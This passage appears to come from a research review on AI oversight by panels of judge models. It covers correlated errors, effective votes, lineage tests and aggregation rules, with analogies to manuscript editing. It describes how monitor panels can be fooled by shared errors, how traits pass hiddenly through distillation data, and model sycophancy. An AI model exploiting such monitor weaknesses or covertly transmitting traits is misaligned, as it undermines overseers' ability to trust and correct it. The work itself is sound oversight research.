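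Training on another model's outputs is closer to word-by-word contamination, because the teacher's influence spreads through the student. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, each on answers from one of three known teachers. They kept the 19 that the training had improved and tried to identify each one's teacher from four candidates. When they chose the candidate whose answers were most predictable to the student, they were right for only two of the 19, which is worse than guessing, because some answers are easy for any model to predict. They then measured how much more predictable each candidate's answers were to the student than to an earlier version of it, and this identified the right teacher for all 19.

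Comparing a model with an earlier version helps separate later changes from what was already there, much like the visible corrections in the papyrus P66. In the final model alone, the two are already mixed together.

The experiment was simpler than most real cases because each student learned from a single teacher in its last stage of training. When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match among the candidate teachers. That is evidence of a link, but the candidates may have learned from one another or from a common source. Rawat and colleagues describe the lineages of modern models as deeply entangled, which is partly why they had to train their own students.

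A student model may even acquire a trait that appears nowhere in its training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes began to favour cats too. The paper attributes this to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and adjusts a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may matter less when developers retrain the whole model.

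*You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports the same kind of transmission through ordinary prose. A teacher model told to love a certain animal paraphrased texts, and training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. A philologist can see a copied error by comparing two pages, but someone could read every one of these paraphrases and find nothing wrong. An auditor would have to test the student's behaviour and then work out where the preference came from.

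Shared feedback is even harder to trace. If two developers train their models on the same human ratings, the models may learn to approve of the same mistakes even though neither model was derived from the other. Testing the weights would correctly show that the models began separately, and testing for a shared training order would reveal no link if each developer had shuffled the ratings independently.

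### Related models and models that fail together

Developers who want to protect their models and overseers who want independent judges mean different things by dependence. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their training began from different random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. That definition suits disputes over whether one developer took another's weights. But an overseer who used it would treat some of the models most likely to share a blind spot as independent.

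Two related judges can still catch some of each other's mistakes, because a model derived from another may have had enough further training to lose some of its parent's errors. On the random questions in the *Stemma* demonstration, the derived model gave a different answer from its parent in eight of 40 cases. An editor can discard a derived manuscript because it normally adds only errors and guesses, but a derived model may have learned something new, so discarding it could throw away useful evidence.

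Lineage tests are therefore more useful to an overseer when they detect a connection than when they don't. Evidence that one judge derives from another is a good reason to suspect that they share errors and to check. An overseer shouldn't treat two judges as independent just because a test detected no connection, since they may have been trained on the same text or be prone to the same wrong answer.

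Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested directly whether similarity in how models write predicts shared mistakes. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, adjusting for length and which characters the answers used. They compared this measure with how often each pair chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. To account for wrong options that many models choose, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers would match anyway.

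Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. The correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22, and other versions of the measure and controls gave averages from −0.11 to −0.34. Even the strongest average explains only about a tenth of the variation in shared errors that remains after the controls.

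The difference was still large enough to have some practical value. Panels of five models chosen to differ as much as possible in how they write gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar ability. Tieman and Markou chose the panels without using the test answers, so an overseer could do the same where no answer key exists.

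## How should judgments with shared errors be combined?

Philologists' rule for combining sources that share errors was to count branches rather than copies, so a hundred manuscripts that descended from one lost copy got one vote between them. An overseer could likewise group AI judges that depend on one another and give each group one vote. How well this works depends on whether the judges' shared errors fall into groups.

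### Manuscripts as judges

Koppel, Michaely and Tal (2016), in *Reconstructing Ancient Literary Texts from Noisy Manuscripts*, treated each manuscript as a judge that gives a verdict on every word of a text. They line the manuscripts up in columns, so that each column holds all the readings at one place. Each manuscript has an unknown reliability, which is the probability that it has the original reading at any given place. The program has to estimate both the reliabilities and the text, and it gets around the circularity by repeated estimation, as Dong and colleagues did with databases. It starts by assuming that all the manuscripts are equally reliable and alternates between two steps:

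- For each place, it calculates how likely each reading is to be the original, giving more weight to reliable manuscripts.
- For each manuscript, it averages the probabilities that its readings are original and takes the result as its new reliability.

It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. If a place has two possible readings, a manuscript that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its reading by 9, while one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5, so one manuscript of the first kind can outweigh five of the second.

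The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a similar procedure in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. Their more detailed model estimates how often each observer gives each answer when a particular answer is true, so it can distinguish a judge who approves too much from one who rejects too much. Both methods assume that the judges' errors are independent.

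That assumption can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose nine judges give yes-or-no verdicts. Five of them copy one source that is right 60% of the time, and the other four are independent and right 80% of the time. The five copies always form a majority, so the program accepts their verdicts and rates them as almost perfect. It rates each independent judge at about 56%, which is how often that judge agrees with the copies. The program then gives the copies even more weight in the next round, and the panel is right only 60% of the time. If the five copies shared one vote, a simple majority would be right 91% of the time.

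Koppel and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. When 20 simulated scribes copied a text directly, their program clearly beat a majority vote. They then simulated 20 copies of the original and 200 copies of those copies, and gave the program only the 200. It did very badly when it ignored which copies came from the same parent copy. When it first reconstructed each parent from its own group of copies and then combined the 20 results, it beat majority voting, whether or not the voting also used the groups. But the researchers had told the program which copies shared a parent.

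### Two tests on copied texts

*Notre Besoin*, the artificial French tradition whose copying history is known, gives a less clear result. PAML, a program borrowed from biology, built a family tree and reconstructed the original with 4.7% of the words wrong. Taking majority votes along the branches of that tree lowered the error to 4.1%. Koppel and colleagues used the tree only to divide the manuscripts into three groups, and got 4.6% wrong. The text has about 1,020 words, so the best and worst of these results differ by about six words.

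The tree came from Armin Hoenen, a computational linguist. In *Lachmannian Archetype Reconstruction for Ancient Manuscript Corpora*, Hoenen (2015) tested the philologists' rule by giving each lost manuscript the reading that most of its immediate descendants have, working up to the top of the tree. By Hoenen's own scoring, this got 97% of the words right, while a plain majority of all thirteen manuscripts, which doesn't use a tree, got 98%.

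Counting branches did worse here, but the tree was nearly random, so the result can't show how well the rule works with a correct tree. The tree scored 55% on the measure used in the Helsinki comparison, where a random tree scores about 50%. The result does show that the rule is only as good as the editor's knowledge of the branches, and that a majority of copies can be a reasonable fallback when that knowledge is bad.

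Koppel and colleagues also tried their method on a chapter of the Babylonian Talmud that survives in 20 manuscripts, most of them fragments. An expert divided these into six groups, the largest with eight manuscripts and the two smallest with one each. Their method disagreed with a majority vote that used the same groups at 448 places. The expert, who didn't know which method had chosen which reading, thought that 80 of these disagreements mattered and could be settled. He preferred the reading chosen by Koppel and colleagues' method in 66 of them.

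Both methods counted groups, so this result supports weighting the groups by reliability but doesn't test whether grouping helps. The group the program rated most reliable consisted of one manuscript that scholars already considered ancient and trustworthy. If the expert shared that opinion, his preference for the manuscript's readings isn't entirely independent confirmation.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

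AI judges are seldom either exact copies of each other or fully independent, so researchers usually measure their dependence on a continuous scale. The standard measure is the effective number of votes, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling.

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of the average vote. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by k. If the votes are correlated, the variance of their average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r, which makes it equal to the variance from averaging fewer independent votes.

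| Average error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The third row uses the correlation that Kohli measured among nine judge models, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6, where r is that correlation.

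Other panels have similar limits. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which would limit a panel of any size to 2.0 independent votes at the lowest correlation and 1.4 at the highest. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. It also found that between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human opinion as accurately as the 32 models did. A panel's effective size therefore depends somewhat on what it is used for.

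Ignoring dependence can also make an evaluation look more conclusive than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred the better ones. The result was significant in 79% of the draws when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

The effective number of votes doesn't measure how accurate the votes are. Nine judges who decide by tossing coins have uncorrelated errors, so they count as nine effective votes. Replacing strong judges with weak ones can therefore raise the effective number of votes while making the verdicts worse.

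### Nine judges on four tasks

Kohli gives the most detailed comparison between a real panel and an independent one. It used nine judges from seven model families and four tasks of 1,000 items each. In the first two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more likely explanation of an event, and in the fourth, the better of two AI responses. For the first three tasks, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

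Kohli estimated how well independent judges would do by simulating votes from each judge's own pattern of errors. For the sentence tasks, the simulation let each judge's error rates differ across easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by how much the annotators disagreed.

| Accuracy | Sentences, set 1 | Sentences, set 2 | Explanations | AI responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
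| Expected if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

More elaborate ways of weighting the votes made little difference. Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority on the first set of sentences, and it recovered at most about a tenth of the shortfall on any task. Weighting judges by their accuracy did no better, even though it used correct answers that an overseer would normally lack. A method that also used the correlations between judges gained 1.4 points on the AI responses but lost 2.5 on the explanations.

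The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items in the first set and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An overseer who treated unanimous judgments as nearly certain would therefore have been far too confident. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where any judge disagreed.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall on the first set to difficult items. This is probably too low, because the simulation treats all items in the same third of human disagreement as equally hard, although some may contain a wrong answer that models are especially likely to choose. Some of the errors are also debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third where the annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

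Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers, and adding some randomness to the models' output didn't make the models more independent. The panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that to 1.94.

Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, because the votes are drawn at random from all the labels for an item, not taken from ten particular people. The comparison also favours people because the answer key is the majority opinion of the same annotators, so a mistake counts as the right answer if most of them made it, but not if most of the models did.

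### Do model families behave like branches?

Counting branches works if sources share errors much more strongly within a branch than between branches. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while judges from different families averaged 0.389. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

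Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven judges. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that pairing judges from different families lowered their error correlation but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

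The philologists' rule works much better for repeated answers from a single model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 models the same questions several times. One model's repeated answers typically had a correlation close to 1, and taking the majority of three hardly reduced the panel's losses. These answers are close to derived copies, and an overseer should count them as one vote.

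Different instructions to the same model fall in between. The 21 combinations of model and prompt in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 votes, and adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt. An overseer can therefore use families as a rough guide, but giving each family a full vote would overstate the evidence by a wide margin.

### What an average correlation can't show

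Two panels of judges can have the same error rates and the same pairwise error correlations, yet perform very differently. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 items, and no two judges' errors are correlated.

| Number of judges who are wrong | Panel A, items | Panel B, items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 52 |
| One | 48 | 36 |
| Two | 0 | 12 |
| All three | 4 | 0 |
| Majority is right | 96 | 88 |

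In both panels, any two judges are both wrong on four items, exactly as many as if they were independent. Both panels therefore have three effective votes. Yet the majority is wrong on four items in Panel A and 12 in Panel B. All of Panel A's judges are wrong on those four items, so choosing among them can't give the right answer, whereas Panel B has at least one correct judgment on every item.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) argues that the rate at which all the models fail together matters more than their average correlation. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no method that selects one of their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. This limit applies to voting, weighted voting, and routing (choosing in advance which model answers each question). A method that writes a new answer could in principle exceed it.

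Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and mistakes in the answer key would also look like joint failures.

The rate of joint failure depended heavily on the format of the questions. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on 10. Lucky guessing explains part of the difference, as on the Colombian law test, so a low rate of joint failure on multiple-choice questions doesn't mean that an overseer could find the correct answers.

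Even when some model was right, Chen's routing programs couldn't predict which one. On a mixture of tests, the best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and choosing perfectly among 15 models for each question would have raised that to 96.7%. One routing program, a language model that read each question and a description of every model's strengths, sent all the questions to the same model. Three other programs gained almost nothing or made the results worse.

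### How many approvals should it take?

An overseer can require more or fewer approvals than a majority. Someone deciding whether to release a medical answer might require every judge to approve it, while someone looking for promising ideas might accept a single approval. The best threshold depends on how common bad items are, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how the judges' errors are related.

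Li and Hai model this by giving each judge a hidden score made of two parts. One part is the same for all the judges and the other is private to each. Adding judges averages out the private parts but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the error of a majority vote approaches a floor:

lowest possible error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of each judge, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Li and Hai found an average ρ of about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the floor at that correlation is about 14%, so unlimited judges would reduce the error only from 20% to 14%. Across the range of correlations they measured, between 21% and 90% of a single judge's error would remain. Correlations between hidden scores are larger than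 those between visible errors, so this ρ can't go into the formula for effective votes. For Chen's mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.78 between hidden scores and 0.53 between visible errors.

Li and Hai tested the approach on 174,384 votes about factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. They used half the items to choose a threshold for each panel and the other half to measure the losses. The loss combines the share of good items rejected with the share of bad items accepted, weighted by how common and how harmful bad items are.

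| How the panel decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold allowing for shared errors | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for how serious each kind of mistake is, and about 18% came from allowing for shared errors. That is a modest gain for estimating the correlation between every pair of judges, which requires items with known answers. An overseer with little labelled data would probably do better to consider first which mistakes are most serious.

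Shared errors can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence than a near-unanimous vote. Suppose good and bad items are equally common, and each of nine judges independently approves 75% of the good items. A shared error leads all nine to approve 10% of the bad items, and each judge independently approves 15% of the other bad items. Approval is then unanimous for 7.5% of the good items and 10% of the bad ones, so a unanimously approved item is more likely to be bad than good. Exactly eight judges approve 22.5% of the good items and almost none of the bad ones.

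Li and Hai show that this can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones. In their data, the average correlations were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.58, though some pairs of models did share more errors on bad items. Unanimous verdicts were also more accurate in Kohli's study. The reversal is therefore a possibility to test for, especially where somebody might design a bad item to fool every judge. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a related precaution, which is to check approvals separately against evidence when the risk of shared error is high.

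### Modelling the shared causes

A program can try to work out what makes judges err together, instead of grouping them or discounting all their votes equally. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and other influences that affect several judges, such as the answer's length. It tries to separate quality from these influences using patterns in how the scores vary together, without knowing any correct answers.

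On six sets of answers with numerical ratings, the method reduced the average error by 12.75% compared with a majority vote. The largest reduction was 26.8%, but averaging the scores achieved most of that on the same dataset, and the method improved on averaging by about 9%. The results were less consistent for choices between two labels or two answers, as these accuracies show.

| Dataset | Majority | Dawid–Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
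|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Civil Comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The second version beat the majority vote on all six datasets, while the first did worse than the majority vote on three. Dawid–Skene lost about 15 points on both PKU datasets, which shows how badly a method can fail when it estimates reliability from agreement among dependent judges.

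These gains are larger than any Kohli got from reweighting votes. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 smaller models, which gave graded scores instead of verdicts. Graded scores contain more information about what the judges are responding to. For example, in a set of academic peer reviews, one influence the method found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

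The method needs a way to identify which pattern reflects quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation shared by all the judges. If length affected all the judges' scores more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality and reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that if judges depend on one another in the same way on good and bad items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundancy. This is a more flexible form of counting branches, because a partly redundant judge keeps part of a vote.

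If the dependence differs between good and bad items, the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other. In an extreme example, each judge approves half of the good items and half of the bad ones, so no single vote contains any information. But the judges mostly vote together on good items and split on bad ones, so strong agreement, whether to approve or reject, identifies a good item. Methods that assume independence can't use this pattern, however many judges there are. The example proves that such cases are possible but doesn't show how common they are. Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than the older methods on three real tasks, using six judges.

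### A panel or the best judge?

Joseph Bédier preferred printing one good manuscript to combining many using a doubtful family tree. An overseer can similarly rely on the best available judge. In Kohli's results, the best judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks and was 0.2 points behind on the fourth. The vote of 15 models on Colombian law also did worse than the best single model.

In several other comparisons, panels also did little or no better than their best member. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best judge alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), panels that took the middle score were never significantly better than their most accurate member. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that panels of three medical models tended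 to perform close to the average of their members and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer.

Voting can fail because weaker judges outvote a stronger one. Chen examined all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and on a hard test a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. When the models were about equally good, combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three from the best model. Voting also helped in *SynthAVE*, where the panel beat every individual judge despite being worth only 2.6 independent votes.

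These comparisons usually make the best judge look better than it is, because researchers choose it using the correct answers to the same test. With nine judges of similar ability, one will come out ahead by luck. Luck could explain some of the smaller differences, but not the 6.5-point gap on 1,000 items in Kohli's second set of sentences.

The best judge can also change with the task. In Kohli's study it was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the first set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. An overseer therefore needs many labelled items from the task at hand. Even with 200, the estimated accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points in either direction. Choosing the best judge without such a test has the same weakness as choosing a manuscript because it is old or easy to read.

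With enough labelled items, an overseer could also choose a better panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong judges had been making the same mistakes, so a weaker judge with different mistakes contributed more. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes the same argument theoretically.

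*Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models* (Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo, 2025) compared Bédier's approach with combining copies, using language models as scribes. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 invented news stories, and six other models rewrote them. The researchers converted every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then scored how close the median of the rewritten versions and the versions from each single model came to the original, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

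| How the models rewrote the stories | Median of all versions | Closest single model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.9609 | 0.9540 |
| With a positive or negative slant | 0.9801 | 0.9807 |

Aguilar-Canto and colleagues' averages don't support their conclusion that the most faithful model gives the best estimate when the rewriting is substantial, as Bédier's approach would suggest. The median was closer for ordinary paraphrases, and the difference for slanted versions was not statistically significant. A different model was most faithful in each test, and the researchers could identify it only because they had the originals. The median also has a limitation, since an editor couldn't print a median of numbers as a readable text.

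The median did well on slanted stories partly because the slants tended to cancel out. The researchers had told three of the models to be negative and the other three to be positive. If all six had been negative, the median would have been negative too.

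## Should an overseer prefer the less expected AI answer?

If AI models all tend to make the same kind of mistake and an overseer knows which kind, the overseer could allow for that tendency, much as editors do when they prefer the harder reading.

When two AI models disagree, an overseer following the rule would discount the answer that a model could more easily have given by mistake in place of the other. This is different from picking the strangest answer. The rule is good advice only if AI errors lean in a direction the overseer knows, such as towards familiar, fluent or agreeable answers. The lean must also be strong enough to outweigh the fact that familiar answers are often right, and the models must not change their answers to suit the rule.

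An invented example shows how strong the lean toward the famous option has to be. Suppose each question has a famous option and an obscure one. A model wrongly picks the famous option 40% of the time when the obscure one is right, but makes the opposite mistake only 5% of the time when the famous one is right. Two models that err independently will then disagree about five times as often when the obscure option is right (0.4 × 0.6 against 0.05 × 0.95).

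If the famous and obscure answers are each right on half the questions, a split favours the obscure answer by 5 to 1. If the famous answer is right on 70% of the questions, those odds fall to 2.2 to 1. At 90%, the odds favour the famous answer by 1.8 to 1, so the overseer should ignore the rule.

### How strongly do AI errors lean?

Models lean towards options with more Wikipedia page views. They also lean towards whatever the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) asked a small model, SmolLM3-3B, 100 true/false questions with and without a statement of the user's opinion. The model changed its answer on 23% of them, while Alibaba's Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 10%. An overseer can easily see the direction of this bias because the user's opinion is in the conversation,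 but its strength is harder to know because it varies between models.

There is less evidence that mistakes tend to sound fluent. Manrique and colleagues scored 11,055 written answers about Colombian law for relevance and correctness, and the correlation between the two was only 0.08. The harder-reading rule would need wrong answers to sound better than right ones, and here they sounded about the same. An overseer should therefore give an answer no credit for sounding relevant, but has no reason to penalize it either.

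Common answers are also right more often than rare ones. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that, across 81,390 pools of eight answers, a majority vote was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 42.5% for an answer picked at random. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was the best way to choose from 12 candidate answers on every benchmark tested, short of using the answer key. An overseer who always discounted the common answer would ignore this evidence.

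How much to trust a majority depends on the question. The study of answer pools also had a judge model rank the answers and compared the judge's choice with a majority vote.

| Share of the available answers that were right | Judge's choice compared with a majority vote |
|---|---|
| Under 12.5% | 6.0 points more accurate |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 7.9 points more accurate |
| Over 62.5% | 3.2 points less accurate |

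The judge's success shows that majorities are less reliable on hard questions, but an overseer without an answer key can't directly tell which questions are hard. Because the judge ranked the answers on their content, its success doesn't show that an answer deserves extra weight for being unusual.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find such questions. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

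The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they remember it as a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. For comparison, most people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with a simplified model of the two questions. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of people would vote yes. Because it isn't, only 67% do. People know both percentages but not which one applies, and each person uses their own vote as a clue. A yes voter thinks there is a 67% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, so predicts 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or about 86% yes votes. A no voter puts the chance at 17% and predicts 71% yes votes.

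| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so no method that uses only those can get both right, but people's predictions of the vote differ. Everyone allows for the possibility that Philadelphia is the capital, so they all predict a "yes" share above the actual 67%. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted and wins, even though most people voted "yes".

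Like the harder-reading rule, this one discounts answers that people would be likely to give anyway. But it measures that likelihood separately for each question, so it doesn't depend on the familiar answer being wrong. For Columbia, it keeps the majority's answer.

When people answered 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

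In the art study, professionals knew that works costing over $30,000 are rare. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work cost more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

The improvement was much larger for state capitals (48% fewer errors) than for general knowledge (14%). In the general-knowledge study, people predicted a nearly even split on 81% of the questions, so their predictions gave the rule little information. The economist Aurélien Baillon points out this weakness in *Better wisdom from crowds* (2017), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. If people only guess at what others think, the rule returns the majority's answer.

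### Tests on language models

The rule works only if some respondents know the right answer and expect others to get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found little sign of this among language models. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions 25 times each, and asked what percentage of language models would say yes.

Applying the rule to each model's own answers made almost no difference. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, the surprisingly popular answer had an average accuracy of 74.0% in the reported figures, compared with 73.6% for the majority answer. No method of combining answers across the five models was consistently best.

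One likely reason is that the models predicted the votes well. The rule works for Philadelphia only because people expect too many yes votes. A model that knows how other models tend to answer will predict the vote correctly even if it doesn't know the truth, so no answer will get more votes than predicted and the rule will have no basis for choosing one.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also argue that surprise can indicate a wrong answer. On 35 two-option questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, so the surprisingly popular answer was right about 20% of the time. But majority votes within single models did equally badly. The exam's organisers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, so almost any rule that follows the models' votes would do badly on the remaining questions, and its opposite would do well.

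Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, if models err independently, the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer a smaller lead on average than a majority vote does. They calculate the models' predictions from how often the models have agreed on other questions, instead of asking the models for them. In their simulation of four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9% of the time and the majority answer 85.1%.

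Ai and colleagues randomly shuffle the option labels on every question, which makes each wrong label equally likely. The shuffling also removes any information about which option is the familiar one, so their version of the rule has no lean towards familiar answers to correct. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether an overseer should allow for such a lean.

A proposed inverse rule gives more weight to predictable agreement. In one example, two models are always right and two answer by coin toss. When both coin-tossers pick the wrong option, the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule then chooses the wrong option because it discounts the two accurate models for agreeing so predictably, while the inverse rule chooses the right one.

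But no method that uses only the answers can distinguish two experts from one random guesser and its copy. If the two models that always agree were copies of a random guesser, the record of which models agree would look exactly the same, and the inverse rule would still favor their answer.

The inverse rule beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points on three real datasets. It helped little with shared errors. On MMLU benchmark questions where at least two of four strong models chose the same wrong option, it raised accuracy from 17.2% to 18.7%.

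Some evidence favours surprising answers where familiar ones are known to mislead. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naman Goel, which found that "surprisingly likely" responses were more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But an overseer seldom knows in advance that the familiar answer to a question is misleading.

Other methods identify correct minority answers by examining the reasons for them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) trains a judge on cases where the majority was wrong and rewards it for choosing minority answers that have better evidence. The judge was up to five points more accurate than a majority vote. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to combine several solutions into one, using a balance of easy and hard examples so that it learns to recover correct minority answers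 without rejecting correct majorities.

### Scattered answers as a warning

Editors suspected trouble where scribes had replaced the same word in several different ways. An overseer can look for similar variation by asking a model the same question repeatedly. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are once they are grouped by meaning. Ten answers with the same meaning score zero bits, while ten split five, three and two among three meanings score about 1.5.

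Disagreement tends to mark harder questions, as it did for Kohli's nine judges, but it also occurs on many questions that the majority gets right. In Ai and colleagues' MMLU test, four strong models disagreed on 31.3% of the questions, but their majority vote was wrong on only 10.7% of the full set. Even if all of those errors occurred where the models disagreed, the majority was still right on about two-thirds of the disputed questions.

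The warning works best when there are many ways to be wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied mathematics problems on which a model's most frequent answer was wrong. On the MATH benchmark, one wrong answer accounted for 65 to 87% of the wrong responses. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the share was 20 to 63%, so an overseer would see more varied answers there.

When a model is confidently wrong, its answers often don't vary at all when the question is repeated. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has a 60% chance of giving it ten times in a row. Making the model's output more random may not help much. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

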